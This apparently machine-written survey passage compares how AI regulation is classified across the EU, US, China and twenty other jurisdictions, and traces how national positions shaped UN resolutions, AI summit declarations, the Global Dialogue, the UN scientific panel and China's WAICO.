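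How strict Japan's AI rules appear depends on whether a researcher labels whole regimes, documents or individual provisions. A researcher who labels regimes would call Japan voluntary, since it has no binding law on general-purpose AI. One who labels documents would reach a similar conclusion about the Japanese government's 2026 guideline for buying and using generative AI, because it creates no legally enforceable duty. But the guideline's individual provisions are strict. Suppliers have to complete check sheets on testing, and their products must be checked before release and again after any major update to the model. A company that does not sell to the Japanese government can ignore these requirements. However, a Japanese expert told researchers that people who receive guidance from a ministry understand it to mean "obey", which the text alone would not show.

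### The EU, the United States and China

Studies that compare whole regulatory regimes are the most common kind. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins, 2024) compares the EU, China and the United States, and looks closely at a California bill on the most powerful models. *Between Innovation and Oversight* (Al-Maamari, 2025) adds the United Kingdom and judges each regime on five criteria, including how well it reduces harm and how easily it adapts. Jian Du's doctoral thesis, *Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI*, compares the EU, the United States and China with the IEEE, an engineers' association that writes technical standards.

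All three comparisons describe the rules in much the same way. The EU has one general law that grades AI systems by risk and puts most of the duties on developers. At the time of writing, the United States relied on existing agencies, voluntary frameworks and the states. China has binding rules, central direction and compulsory registration. In Britain, which only Al-Maamari covers, the regulators for finance, medicines and data protection each write their own guidance.

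Scholars disagree about which regimes resemble each other. Chun and colleagues call China a hybrid. Like the United States, it writes separate rules for separate uses, such as recommendation algorithms and chatbots, but like the EU, it sets them centrally, while provinces and companies compete under them. Al-Maamari groups China with the EU as strong top-down regulators, while Du sets China apart as state-centric. Each grouping is defensible because resemblance depends on the feature compared. China resembles the EU in where its rules come from, the United States in having many AI laws rather than one, and neither in whether a citizen can contest a decision.

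Two of the studies seem to contradict each other on how strictly China enforces its AI rules. Chun and colleagues describe enforcement as relatively lax, writing that large companies such as Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba have to comply fully, while smaller ones get informal leeway as long as they attract little public attention. Al-Maamari lists rapid implementation and enforcement as the Chinese system's key strength. Both draw on earlier literature, and neither counts inspections, orders or fines. Both could be right if the government moves fast when it sees a threat and otherwise leaves small firms alone. The CAC's campaign of spring 2026, which hit more than 14,000 products, must have reached many small firms, but it also suggests that many had operated undisturbed until then.

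The figures that Chun and colleagues give are weak evidence for their claims. To show that registration slows innovation, they compare the 546 AI models registered in China by March 2024, 70 of them large language models, with more than 500,000 open models on the platform Hugging Face. Anyone can upload a model to Hugging Face, including a slightly altered copy of someone else's, whereas Chinese companies register what they offer to the public, so the totals would be far apart even if regulation had no effect. They also write that the EU's AI Act prohibits activities unless it explicitly permits them, although their own account describes a bottom tier of AI systems that the Act leaves unregulated. Their American material centres on President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

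A regime can be labeled correctly without it being clear how much of the market it affects. Al-Maamari cites a study in which the appliedAI Institute for Europe tried to classify more than 100 AI systems by risk. It rated 18% as high-risk and 42% as low-risk, and could not classify the remaining 40%. Whether the EU's regime is strict for a given company may depend on how regulators classify the systems in that 40%.

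Du's thesis relies more on counting than the other comparisons do. Du counted how often the documents mention particular ideas in each of the codebook's six parts (ethical principles, regulatory approaches, institutions, risk management, implementation and global matters). The table gives the shares for regulatory approaches.

| Category | EU | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding legislation | 35.7% | 13.6% | 37.9% |
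| Regulation combined with guidance | 24.7% | 25.4% | 25.3% |
| Non-binding guidelines | 18.2% | 34.6% | not used |
| Self-regulation | 11.1% | 19.1% | 2.7% |
| Complementary soft law | 10.1% | 7.4% | not used |
| State-guided development | not used | not used | 19.8% |
| Mandatory compliance mechanisms | not used | not used | 14.3% |

Du concludes that China "overwhelmingly" emphasises binding legislation, but China's share is only two percentage points higher than Europe's. Du also uses different categories for different countries. China's share would rise to 52% if "mandatory compliance mechanisms" counted as binding legislation. China has no category for non-binding guidelines, although Du's sources include several non-binding Chinese ethics codes. These differences in categories partly explain why China's rules look more compulsory than Europe's in Du's comparison.

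The results also depend on which texts were counted. Du's list of binding Chinese sources includes the laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information but not the Interim Measures, the basis of chatbot filing, though the count also draws on unnamed "sectoral AI regulations". For the AI Act, the list uses the 2021 proposal, which predates the chapter on general-purpose models. Counting mentions is also a weak way to measure legal duties, since a strategy can praise legislation in every chapter without creating any obligations. The low American figure for binding legislation holds up despite these objections and is consistent with the other two studies.

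### Documents from four international bodies

Turobov, Coyle and Harding (2025) argue in *Pragmatic pluralism* that the usual account, in which the United States and China race for AI while the EU tries to write the rules, leaves out most of the world. They set aside the great powers' domestic laws and analyse 327 individual official texts from 2015 to 2024: 72 from APEC, a forum of Pacific Rim economies; 85 from ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states; 99 from the African Union; and 71 from the G20 group of major economies. A language model did the first round of coding. The researchers then checked the quotations, worked out the themes by hand and mapped the connections between them.

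All four bodies prioritised the same ten themes: digital transformation, the digital economy, transformative AI, gender equality, policy development, education and skills, international cooperation, work and labour, climate and environmental policy, and AI strategy. Several of these are so broad that almost any official text on AI would mention them, so agreement on them is less surprising. The shared focus on gender equality and climate is better evidence of what these bodies care about. None of the ten themes is about weapons, loss of control or the testing of dangerous models.

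This overlap is the basis for the paper's main claim, called functional equivalence, that different tools can do the same job. To reduce bias in algorithms, for instance, APEC favours regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test products under supervision, and ASEAN asks for fairness safeguards when companies deploy a system. The African Union wants training data that represents African cultures, and the G20 wants data in varied languages. If the claim holds, governments could cooperate without adopting each other's laws.

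The study shows that the four bodies name the same problem, but not that their tools solve it equally well, because it compares texts rather than results. A sandbox might catch a biased credit-scoring program that representative data would not have prevented, or representative data might prevent bias that a sandbox would miss. Finding out would require comparing loan decisions in places that used each tool. Some of the tools also have opposing aims. In one of the study's examples, the African Union asserts sovereignty over data to prevent "digital colonialism", while APEC promotes the flow of data across borders. Both may be sensible responses to local conditions, but they would have very different effects on a cloud company that wants to move African health records to Singapore.

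Chile provides a better example of equivalence. An expert there told Schwab and colleagues that companies at first resisted the national consumer agency's recommendation on AI transparency, but that chatbots on Chilean commercial websites now identify themselves as AI. South Korea pursues the same result through a statute with fines. The Chilean evidence is one person's account of one market, but it covers what companies did as well as what officials wrote.

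The study's evidence is less specific to the non-Western world than its framing suggests. APEC includes the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and the G20 includes the United States, the EU and several of its largest members. The study's claim that a global majority with 62% of the world's GDP is rejecting a choice between the great powers uses APEC's share of GDP, which includes the American and Chinese economies. ASEAN's pledge to help women, young people and rural communities use AI, which the study quotes as the ASEAN version of a shared priority, comes from a joint statement with the United States. The African Union's texts are the largest group and the clearest evidence for the study's argument.

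### Single provisions in twenty jurisdictions

Schwab and colleagues chose jurisdictions that matter as markets or rule-makers but have no developer at the technical frontier, which they set at 10^26 operations of training computation. The sample covers the EU and nineteen other jurisdictions, including France, Japan, India, Kenya, Peru and the United Arab Emirates, and deliberately excludes the United States and China. France and Canada are borderline because Mistral and Cohere train general-purpose models there, though below the threshold. Britain presumably qualifies because Google DeepMind, though based in London, belongs to an American company.

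The team looked for rules in four areas: assessing large-scale risks, testing models, prohibiting certain uses or abilities (with ways to detect breaches), and reporting serious incidents. Sixteen of the twenty countries cover at least three areas. Germany is among the sixteen only because EU law applies there. Its own rules cover two areas, so without EU law the count is fifteen. The sixteen also include Chile, whose only coverage comes from a bill.

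Only 85 of the 382 provisions, or 22%, are in binding law. The EU has 26 of them and Brazil 18, together more than half, while ten jurisdictions have none of their own. Britain's 12 are all in two statutes, on online safety and on crime, which cover platforms and offenders. None of the 12 puts a duty on companies that provide general-purpose models. The number of documents a jurisdiction has is a poor guide to what its binding law covers. Britain has 16 documents and South Korea has five, but South Korea has written the only home-grown set of binding rules that defines powerful AI, sets a threshold and places duties on the provider.

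The gap between the number of provisions and the number that are binding is widest for testing. Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions have 136 testing provisions between them, of which six are binding. The headline finding is that only the EU requires developers to evaluate their models, but the detailed results also list Article 30 of South Korea's act as a binding provision that applies to developers. At most two of the twenty jurisdictions therefore impose such a duty. Of the 136 provisions, 90 allow the company or agency to do its own testing.

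Eleven jurisdictions have set up a body to evaluate AI, but only the EU's AI Office can act on what it finds. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models that companies choose to submit and cannot require changes. Schwab and colleagues think each country could close this gap between expertise and authority without waiting for a treaty. China would have been a useful comparison because failing the official tests there has consequences, though these mostly concern what chatbots say.

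Of the 127 prohibitions the comparison found, 90 forbid a use, 24 an ability and 13 an outcome. Regulators can test for an ability before release, but they can usually detect a forbidden use only after someone has committed it. Only one prohibition concerns chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none concerns an AI system's ability to carry out cyberattacks. The Chinese filing standard's omission of catastrophic risks is therefore closer to normal than it looks beside the safety policies of Western AI companies.

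Governments that address loss of control mean different things by it. Ethics principles in the Emirates rule out AI that autonomously hurts or deceives people. The Australian state of New South Wales asks its agencies about limits on self-replication and about switches that stop a system at once. India's guidelines recommend that a person approve critical actions. Under the EU's code of practice, developers commit not to proceed when a risk is too high. No two of these share a threshold, so negotiators would have little shared practice to turn into a treaty.

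Incident reporting is weaker still. Ten of the twenty jurisdictions have no rule of their own that requires serious incidents to be reported. Only three provisions set both a deadline and a penalty for missing it: two in EU law and one in a resolution for Brazil's courts. Only the EU and South Korea define powerful AI with a numerical threshold, and their thresholds differ. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, while South Korea requires 10^26 and two further conditions. A developer whose model took 5 × 10^25 operations to train would therefore have extra duties for powerful AI in the EU but not in South Korea.

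Schwab and colleagues built their definitions from the EU's AI Act, the OECD and the G7's Hiroshima process, and they acknowledge that the EU scores best partly for that reason. They tried to correct for this, for example by setting a lower threshold for systemic risk than the EU does. The pattern also held when they excluded documents that define only generative AI. A larger limitation is that they deliberately study only risk reduction and leave out computing power, skills and local languages, which they describe as the more pressing half of the question for many governments. A country that put its effort there would be recorded as having no measures. South Africa, which withdrew its draft AI policy in April 2026, has nothing recorded in any of the four areas the study covers.

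### How well the three models hold up

Much of this literature draws on Bradford's division of regimes into market-driven, rights-driven and state-driven. Wenlong Li objects that this division overlooks disputes within each regime and the gap between written rules and enforcement, and the comparisons support both points.

The label "rights-driven" fits one side of the arguments over the EU's AI Act better than it fits the Act itself. The Act began as a product safety law, and the European Parliament added fundamental rights protections despite resistance from the Commission. The threshold of 10^25 operations was reportedly a compromise between the two institutions, one wanting 10^24 and the other 10^26. President Macron openly lobbied for exemptions that would help open-source developers such as Mistral.

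The United States had a similar split. In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to write safety protocols, hire outside auditors every year and be able to shut a model down completely. The governor vetoed it. The label "market-driven" describes the veto but not the legislature's decision to pass the bill. In China, local governments that compete for AI companies have different aims from the central regulator.

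Most countries also fall outside Bradford's three models. Schwab and colleagues sorted twenty countries by legal structure and found six patterns, none of which matches those models.

- South Korea has one general statute with detailed rules beneath it.
- France and Germany take their binding law from the EU and add guidance.
- Britain and Australia spread their rules over many documents, mostly non-binding.
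- Kenya has announced a strategy and is waiting for a law.
- Taiwan and the Emirates bind particular sectors or zones and leave the rest to guidance.
- Chile and Nigeria have only a bill.

Bradford could reply that she set out to describe only three powers, and that the others borrow from them. That is a fair defence of her book, but a weaker defence of work that uses the three labels to classify countries worldwide.

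The American restrictions of 2026 are the hardest test because the United States is one of the three powers. In June a presidential order called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release, and stated that it did not require licensing. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, called the result a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

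Bradford's "market-driven" label still describes ordinary American AI products quite well, but it no longer predicts what will happen when a developer is about to release one of the most capable models. A defender of her typology could reply that she always expected the American state to step in for national security, and that export controls are a national security tool. But this exception now covers the most capable models on the market, which are also the ones that people worried about catastrophic risk care about most.

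All of the methods described above would have missed the change. A researcher coding the June order would have recorded a voluntary framework, because the text sets one up. Schwab and colleagues exclude national security instruments, so their data would have left out the export controls even if it had covered the United States. A label given to the whole regime in 2024 or 2025 would have been out of date. Two models disappeared from the market for almost three weeks, which is the evidence that the framework was more than voluntary.

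### What counting texts cannot show

The reliability of the coding is uncertain. Researchers usually test a codebook by having two people code the same texts separately and calculating how often they agree beyond what chance would produce. The standard measure, Cohen's kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If two coders each mark 22 of 100 provisions as binding and agree on 80 of the 100, kappa is only (0.80 − 0.66) ÷ (1 − 0.66), or roughly 0.4, because two people marking at random at that rate would agree on about 66. The coders would agree on only 12 of the 22 provisions that each of them called binding.

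Du planned to use several coders and calculate kappa, a measure of their agreement, but gives no figure for it with the tables of regulatory approaches. Schwab and colleagues used a language model to help extract 471 of their 587 records, 98 of them from translated text. A researcher confirmed or corrected every field, and outside experts then reviewed the results for each country. These checks should catch plain errors, but they don't measure whether a second person would have made the same judgments, and a researcher who sees the model's suggestion first may be inclined to accept it.

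Disagreement over coding probably matters little for questions such as whether a text is a statute. It matters more for categories that require interpretation, such as "enforceable soft law", which depends on the powers of the body that issued the guidance. For example, the team coded a 2026 guidance note from the Emirates' central bank as soft law because of its legal form, but an expert reviewer pointed out that a bank that ignores the note risks losing its licence.

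The same example shows why the studies reveal so little about enforcement. Schwab and colleagues say they record what a text requires, not whether anyone complies. They interviewed experts on only three countries, Canada, Chile and Japan, and relied on written reviews for the rest. Comparing enforcement would require knowing how many companies each rule covers and what inspections, orders and fines followed. Few regulators publish all of that, and the CAC does not. Turobov and colleagues suggest that in the bodies they studied, capacity-building works as enforcement because members help one another comply. That may be true of a government that wants to comply and lacks the means, but training puts no pressure on a government or company that is unwilling.

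The effects of national rules on risk are even harder to measure. The AI Incident Database, a public record of reported harms, listed 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 the year before. More use of AI, more attention from journalists or more dangerous systems could each explain the rise. Requiring companies to report incidents would also make a country look more dangerous than a neighbour without that rule, at least for the first few years. For catastrophic risk, there is no record of past disasters to compare, so researchers would have to look for differences in the models themselves, such as how often they refuse to help with a weapon. Developers mostly sell the same model everywhere, so users in Nairobi and Seoul may get identical answers, although South Korea has a binding AI law and Kenya does not.

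## How national positions enter summits, UN texts and bilateral talks

Governments that regulate AI very differently at home still have to agree on one text when they meet. The steps are much the same at a summit and at the UN. A government announces a concept, often in a speech by its leader, and looks for other governments to sponsor it. A host country or a pair of co-chairs writes a draft. Diplomats negotiate the wording until no government objects strongly enough to block it, and then each government signs, stays away or, at the UN, asks for a vote.

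Capacity-building has gone through all of these steps since 2023. The term means helping countries obtain the computing power, skills, data and institutions they need to use and govern AI. China has pushed hard for the idea, and enough of the texts are public to show which wording was kept.

### From a speech to a resolution

In October 2023 Xi Jinping announced a Global AI Governance Initiative at a forum on the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme. Days later China's UN ambassador asked the Secretary-General to circulate the text to the General Assembly (Zhang, 2023, *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*). This step is easy for a government to take, because circulating a paper does not oblige anyone else to respond to it.

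The last of the Initiative's eleven points proposes help for developing countries "to bridge the gap in AI and its governance capacity". The term "capacity-building" does not appear in the Initiative. Other points cover sovereignty, open-source technology and trade restrictions. One point, which is close to China's domestic system, calls for testing by level of risk and for AI technologies that people can review, monitor and trace.

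The United States brought the first full resolution to the Assembly, a text on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI that members adopted in March 2024 with China and 122 other countries as co-sponsors. China brought its own in July, having narrowed the eleven points to one main subject. Xinhua's *China leads global AI cooperation as 140 nations co-sponsor UN resolution* (2024) reports four rounds of consultations among member states. More than 140 countries sponsored the resolution, the United States supported it, and the Assembly adopted it without a vote, according to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*. Fu Cong, who had succeeded Zhang as ambassador, called the American resolution "more general" and described the two as complementary.

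The table sets the Initiative beside the agreed wording in the UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024).

| Subject | China's Initiative, 2023 | General Assembly resolution, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Help for poorer countries | "bridge the gap in AI and its governance capacity" | "capacity-building", in the title and throughout |
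| Trade restrictions | Opposition to "unilateral coercive measures" | "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" |
| Open source | AI available to the public "under open-source terms" | "consider the benefits and risks" |
| Rights | "the rights and interests of humanity" | "full respect, promotion and protection of human rights" |
| Checks on AI | "testing and assessment system based on AI risk levels" | None |
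| Institutions | "an international institution to govern AI" | A "central and coordinating role" for the UN in development cooperation |

China gave up much of its wording to get the resolution adopted. The Initiative never uses the phrase "human rights", while the resolution uses it repeatedly. The attack on coercive measures, which was aimed at American export controls, became a phrase about business that the United States could accept because it contains no accusation. Fu still used that phrase on the day of adoption, when he criticised a US Treasury proposal to restrict investment in Chinese AI and argued that such measures did not foster an inclusive business environment.

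Developing countries got less than the title suggests. The Assembly endorsed the transfer of technology "on mutually agreed terms", so its owners can refuse. It encouraged richer members to give more help but set no amounts or deadlines.

The resolution omits the testing system, the part of the Initiative that most resembled state oversight. Other governments may have objected to it, or the Chinese drafters may never have included it, since a narrow text about help for poor countries attracts more sponsors than one about how governments should check AI. In either case, China had an opportunity to promote its approach to regulation at the UN, but the resolution it obtained was about a different subject. It later pursued the idea of a new institution outside the UN by founding the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization.

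### The Group of Friends and the 2025 drafts

Governments often form a "group of friends" at the UN to keep a resolution they care about from being forgotten. China and Zambia launched one in New York on 3 December 2024. Lingua Sinica's *China and Zambia Co-Host Inaugural Meeting of Group of Friends* reports that representatives of more than 80 countries attended. They included American, French and British diplomats, according to China Daily's *China-proposed group to boost AI cooperation*.

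Lingua Sinica notes that Fu presented Xi's Initiative as the basis of the group's work. It interprets his references to "fairness and inclusiveness" and "multilateralism" as a way of promoting state-centred regulation over norms that stress individual rights. That may well be Beijing's purpose, but a Zambian official who wants computing power can join the group without endorsing China's AI filing rules. The acting permanent secretary from Zambia's finance ministry spoke about closing the AI divide and supporting the UN's role.

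The next chance to use the concept came in 2025, when Spain and Costa Rica guided negotiations on two new UN bodies, the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. In an early draft of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025), the relevant item on the Dialogue's agenda read "capacity gaps". The 24 June draft expanded this to 41 words, with references to high-performance computing and skills in developing countries, and added a new item on open-source software and open AI models.

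The plan for follow-up to the Dialogue also changed. The table compares the drafts, including the United Nations version of 17 July, with the final text in the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025).

| Version | Capacity item | What should follow the Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Second draft, June | 2 words | A chapter on AI in a wider UN review of digital policy |
| Third draft, 24 June | 41 words | Consultations on a resolution on AI governance |
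| Fourth draft, 17 July | 41 words | Negotiations on a declaration |
| Adopted text, 26 August | 41 words | Consultations on "common understandings" |

For a few weeks the drafters considered a separate General Assembly resolution on AI governance, but by August they had settled for consultations that would feed into the wider review. They kept the capacity item at full length.

The drafts do not show who asked for which words. The most likely source of the longer item is the Group of 77 and China, the UN's main bloc of developing countries. When the General Assembly adopted the resolution, Iraq's delegate, speaking for the group, said it had shown "considerable flexibility" but had not given up its core priorities, including robust capacity-building, according to the UN's *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

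The drafters also reused part of the 2024 resolution. Both texts have a paragraph on the work of UN agencies, with the same wording about "conducting research, mapping and analysis" and "tailored assistance". In 2024 the Assembly "calls upon" the agencies to act, while in 2025 it uses weaker verbs and "encourages" them "to take into consideration" what the panel and the Dialogue contribute. The concept had become routine UN language, but it had no budget. The Assembly asked the Secretary-General to support both bodies within existing resources, and left travel for delegates from poorer countries to voluntary donors.

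### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The AI summits are held outside the UN. The host chooses the theme and leads the drafting, and a government that dislikes the text can decline to sign it.

| Summit | Main subject of the text | Signatories | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Safety of the most capable AI | 28 countries and the EU | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers) | Thresholds for severe risk | 27 countries and the EU | Did not sign | Signed |
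| Paris, February 2025 | Inclusive and sustainable AI | More than 50 countries and the European Commission | Signed | Did not sign |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Sharing the benefits of AI | 91 countries and organisations | Signed | Signed |

Britain called the first meeting the AI Safety Summit. In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the governments there agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and singled out cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of concern. They also welcomed policies to help developing countries strengthen "AI capacity building", a subject China emphasizes, but gave it only a minor place in the text.

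In Seoul the ministers were more specific. According to The Independent, they agreed to develop a shared threshold for when a model's abilities pose a severe risk, such as helping someone acquire chemical or biological weapons or evading human oversight through deception. China took part in the talks but did not sign. Brazil and Ireland, which had signed at Bletchley, are also missing from the countries listed in the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), while Mexico and New Zealand are new to the list.

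Beijing may have objected to the venue, or to committing itself internationally to a number that others would help set, rather than to thresholds themselves. Chinese companies signed their safety pledge that December, and Shanghai AI Lab helped publish its red lines the following summer.

France renamed the meeting the AI Action Summit. Participants came from more than 100 countries, according to the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). Down To Earth's *India, China, over 50 other countries sign declaration* reports that discussion of risk was sidelined while AI's energy use got more attention. The signatories agreed on the need to reduce inequalities and help developing countries. The United States and Britain did not sign. A Western host had therefore moved the subject away from catastrophic risk before the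 summits reached the Global South, and Western governments were divided over the result.

India named its meeting the AI Impact Summit and got both the United States and China to endorse the New Delhi Declaration, which came out a day later than most people expected. Fortune (2026) judged the week "big on investment, thinner on binding commitments". The declaration began with 88 endorsements, and IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reports that Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala brought the total to 91 within days.

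Vikaspedia, an Indian government information portal, lists respect for national sovereignty among the declaration's principles. Xi's Initiative also stressed sovereignty, but India has long had its own reasons to insist on it, so its inclusion in the declaration alone does not show Chinese influence.

The number of signatories roughly tripled between the Bletchley and New Delhi summits, while the focus moved from AI's dangers to its benefits. The two changes probably reinforced each other. A country with no developer of advanced models can contribute little to an agreement on thresholds but has a lot to gain from one on access. Broad aims are also easier to endorse than thresholds, though the United States refused to sign the broad text in Paris.

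### The first Global Dialogue

The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance opened in Geneva on 6 July 2026, co-chaired by the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. Unlike earlier AI summits, it was open to every member state. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a post on the European Journal of International Law's blog, EJIL: Talk!, reports more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states. The co-chairs' summary, as reported in CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*, lists more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries. The higher count may include people who registered but did not attend. By either count, far more countries took part than the seven that belonged to all the main AI initiatives outside the UN in 2024.

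The United Nations had proposed "Bridging AI divides: capacity-building, access and digital foundations" as one of the themes, and put the 41-word item and the open-source item under it. Safe and trustworthy AI was a separate theme.

Before the UN Global Dialogue, the organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions. *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), a press release from the ITU, the UN's digital agency, reports that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first. Most of the others, from business, research, technical bodies and civil society, ranked safety first.

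The ranking shows only the order of priorities, so a government that put capacity first may have put safety a close second. Most UN members are developing countries, and if they responded in proportion to their numbers, their priorities would dominate the governments' ranking even if every rich country put safety first. Still, the result casts doubt on the assumption that most states share the priorities of AI safety experts. It also undermines the idea that Beijing imposed the subject of capacity-building, since governments wrote their own submissions and the G77 had been asking for it for years.

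In Geneva, human rights divided the delegations more clearly than capacity did. EJIL: Talk! found no reference to human rights, dignity or freedom in the statements of the Group of 77 and China, the Group of Friends, Türkiye or Japan. The EU, Australia and Uruguay all referred to international human rights law. The Group of Friends exists to follow up the 2024 resolution, which mentions human rights several times, but its members dropped the phrase once they no longer needed everyone's agreement. Japan's omission and Uruguay's inclusion show that the split was not simply between the West and everyone else.

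EJIL: Talk! argues that universal access to AI technology is the only theme on which the Dialogue could produce real commitments, because it fits the UN's development work and came up in many statements. The 2025 funding terms give reason to doubt this, and governments agree about access partly because nobody has yet asked them to pay for it.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres named four priorities for the years ahead: safety, red lines, capacity and transparency, according to IISD, a Canadian think tank. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas where the co-chairs' summary found "emerging convergence": AI's promise for development, the divides in computing power and skills, human rights with the protection of children, and the need for international cooperation. Capacity features in the first two. Neither safety, which most groups had ranked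 first, nor Guterres' red lines is a separate area. The co-chairs were recording where delegations agreed, and delegations agreed most easily on capacity, which governments already preferred.

### Experts who speak for themselves

Governments also influence the debate through the scientists they nominate, though less directly, because these scientists are supposed to act independently of the governments that chose them.

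The 40 members of the UN panel serve in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General chose them from more than 2,600 candidates after an open call. No more than two members may share a nationality or affiliation. The July 2025 draft capped only affiliation, which would have allowed many Americans or Chinese from different institutions. China, Germany and the United States have two members each, and 34 other countries have one. Only 15 of the 40 come from the EU, Britain, the United States, Canada or Australia, and eight come from Africa. Nationality is an imperfect guide to members' views, though, since researchers often train and work abroad.

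The panel's independence was already in dispute when the Assembly appointed it in February 2026. Ukraine's delegate objected to the Russian member, who he said had close links to Russian institutions, including a leading state-owned bank. Britain's delegate asked the members to publish how they would handle evidence and disagreements. China's delegate asked them to treat capacity-building as a "core issue", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*.

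The panel's preliminary report, released on 1 July, covers seven fields, from the science of AI to child safety, and a full report is due in 2027. Members had to reach broad consensus but did not have to endorse every point. They wrote that the AI divide concerns both access to AI and the ability to influence its development. They also found that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. This is also a safety problem, because a regulator who cannot test a model cannot tell whether it is dangerous or carries another government's censorship.

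This passage is weak evidence of Chinese influence. It matches what China asked for in February, but also what the G77 wanted and what any researcher from a country without AI laboratories would notice. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI also warned that concentrating AI in a few firms and countries could enable "authoritarian capture", wording that Chinese diplomats would be unlikely to propose. The panel's Chinese members either accepted it or lacked the votes to remove it.

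The governments at the Bletchley summit, among them China, India, Kenya and Nigeria, commissioned a separate expert report, the International AI Safety Report. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominate one adviser, and more than 100 experts contribute. The experts have full discretion over the content, so a government's adviser can argue for a point but cannot require the report to include it.

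The two reports differ most in scope. The summit report deals with the capabilities, risks and safety of general-purpose AI. The UN panel also covers opportunities, including in health, farming, education and the economy. A government that cares mainly about catastrophic risk will find the summit report more useful, while one that cares mainly about access will prefer the panel's. The Canadian scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the summit report and co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa of the Philippines, because the Assembly required one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country.

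### The United States and China

In 2024 the United States and China supported each other's UN resolutions on AI. Fu Cong, China's UN ambassador, thanked the United States for its "positive role" in the negotiations on China's resolution.

Both resolutions left out military uses of AI, as did the 2025 text on the panel and the Dialogue. The United States and China therefore had to discuss the most dangerous uses elsewhere. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi met in Peru and agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. They needed no co-sponsors or co-chairs, and the other nuclear powers had no part in the wording. But the agreement was a statement by two leaders, with no provision for inspections, and either country can abandon it without having to explain itself to anyone else.

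The Trump administration took a harder line at the UN. In August 2025 it let the Assembly create the panel and the Dialogue by consensus, but in February 2026 it demanded a vote on the panel's members. The American delegate called both bodies a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and urged the UN not to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition. The Assembly appointed the members by 117 votes to two, with only Paraguay joining the United States in opposition. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and 72 members did not vote.

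That was on 12 February. By 21 February the United States and China had both endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, which covers much of the same ground as the UN texts on sharing the benefits of AI. The United States therefore probably objected less to the subject than to having governments settle it at the UN, where every state has one vote. China prefers the UN for much the same reason, since the G77 gives it a large and usually friendly audience there.

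Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), a briefing for a dialogue that July, reaches a gloomier conclusion, stated in its title. When Xi went to Washington in the autumn, the two countries had one AI declaration in common from that year and disagreed over the UN panel.

### What a signature commits a government to

The United States cannot block the General Assembly by voting against it, as the February vote showed. Its opposition can still make the result matter less, because American companies build many of the leading models and the panel cannot make them open their laboratories. UN diplomats therefore make large concessions to keep every country's support, as the scaled-back plans of 2025 show.

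Governments risk little by endorsing these texts, because General Assembly resolutions of this kind are recommendations and the summit declarations are voluntary. A government that endorsed "full respect" for human rights in 2024 can leave them out of its next speech, and one that welcomed capacity-building can decline to fund it. South Korea went further on its own. It co-hosted the summit that called for thresholds and then wrote one into law, though no summit text required it to.

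These texts are not binding, which also explains why states with such different rules keep signing them. China could accept human rights language in 2024 because no court or official would apply it to Chinese chatbots. The United States could accept a fair and open "business environment" because the phrase did not affect US export controls. If the texts had been binding, both governments would have had to contest that wording.

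When the Dialogue meets again in New York in May 2027, its next co-chairs will try to agree on the common understandings. The panel's members hold their seats until February 2029, but the Assembly will review its digital policy in the session that opens in September 2027 and can decide then whether the panel and the Dialogue continue on their present terms.

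## The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization

China called for an international AI institution in 2023 and has pursued it outside the UN. The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) has its headquarters in Shanghai and had 38 signatories by November 2026. The functions in its founding agreement mostly concern access to technology and coordination between governments. None of them involves checking an AI system, although WAICO would be the obvious choice if Beijing wanted to spread its methods of state oversight.

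### Proposal and signature

Premier Li Qiang announced the plan for the organization on 26 July 2025 at the opening of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC), an annual event in Shanghai. According to China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025), he called for governments to work together so that AI would serve everyone. China published a thirteen-point Global AI Governance Action Plan at the same time. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026) lists the action plan's six principles, which do not include human rights. The principles are that AI should benefit people, serve development, and stay safe and controllable, and that governments should respect one another's sovereignty, include every country fairly, and cooperate openly.

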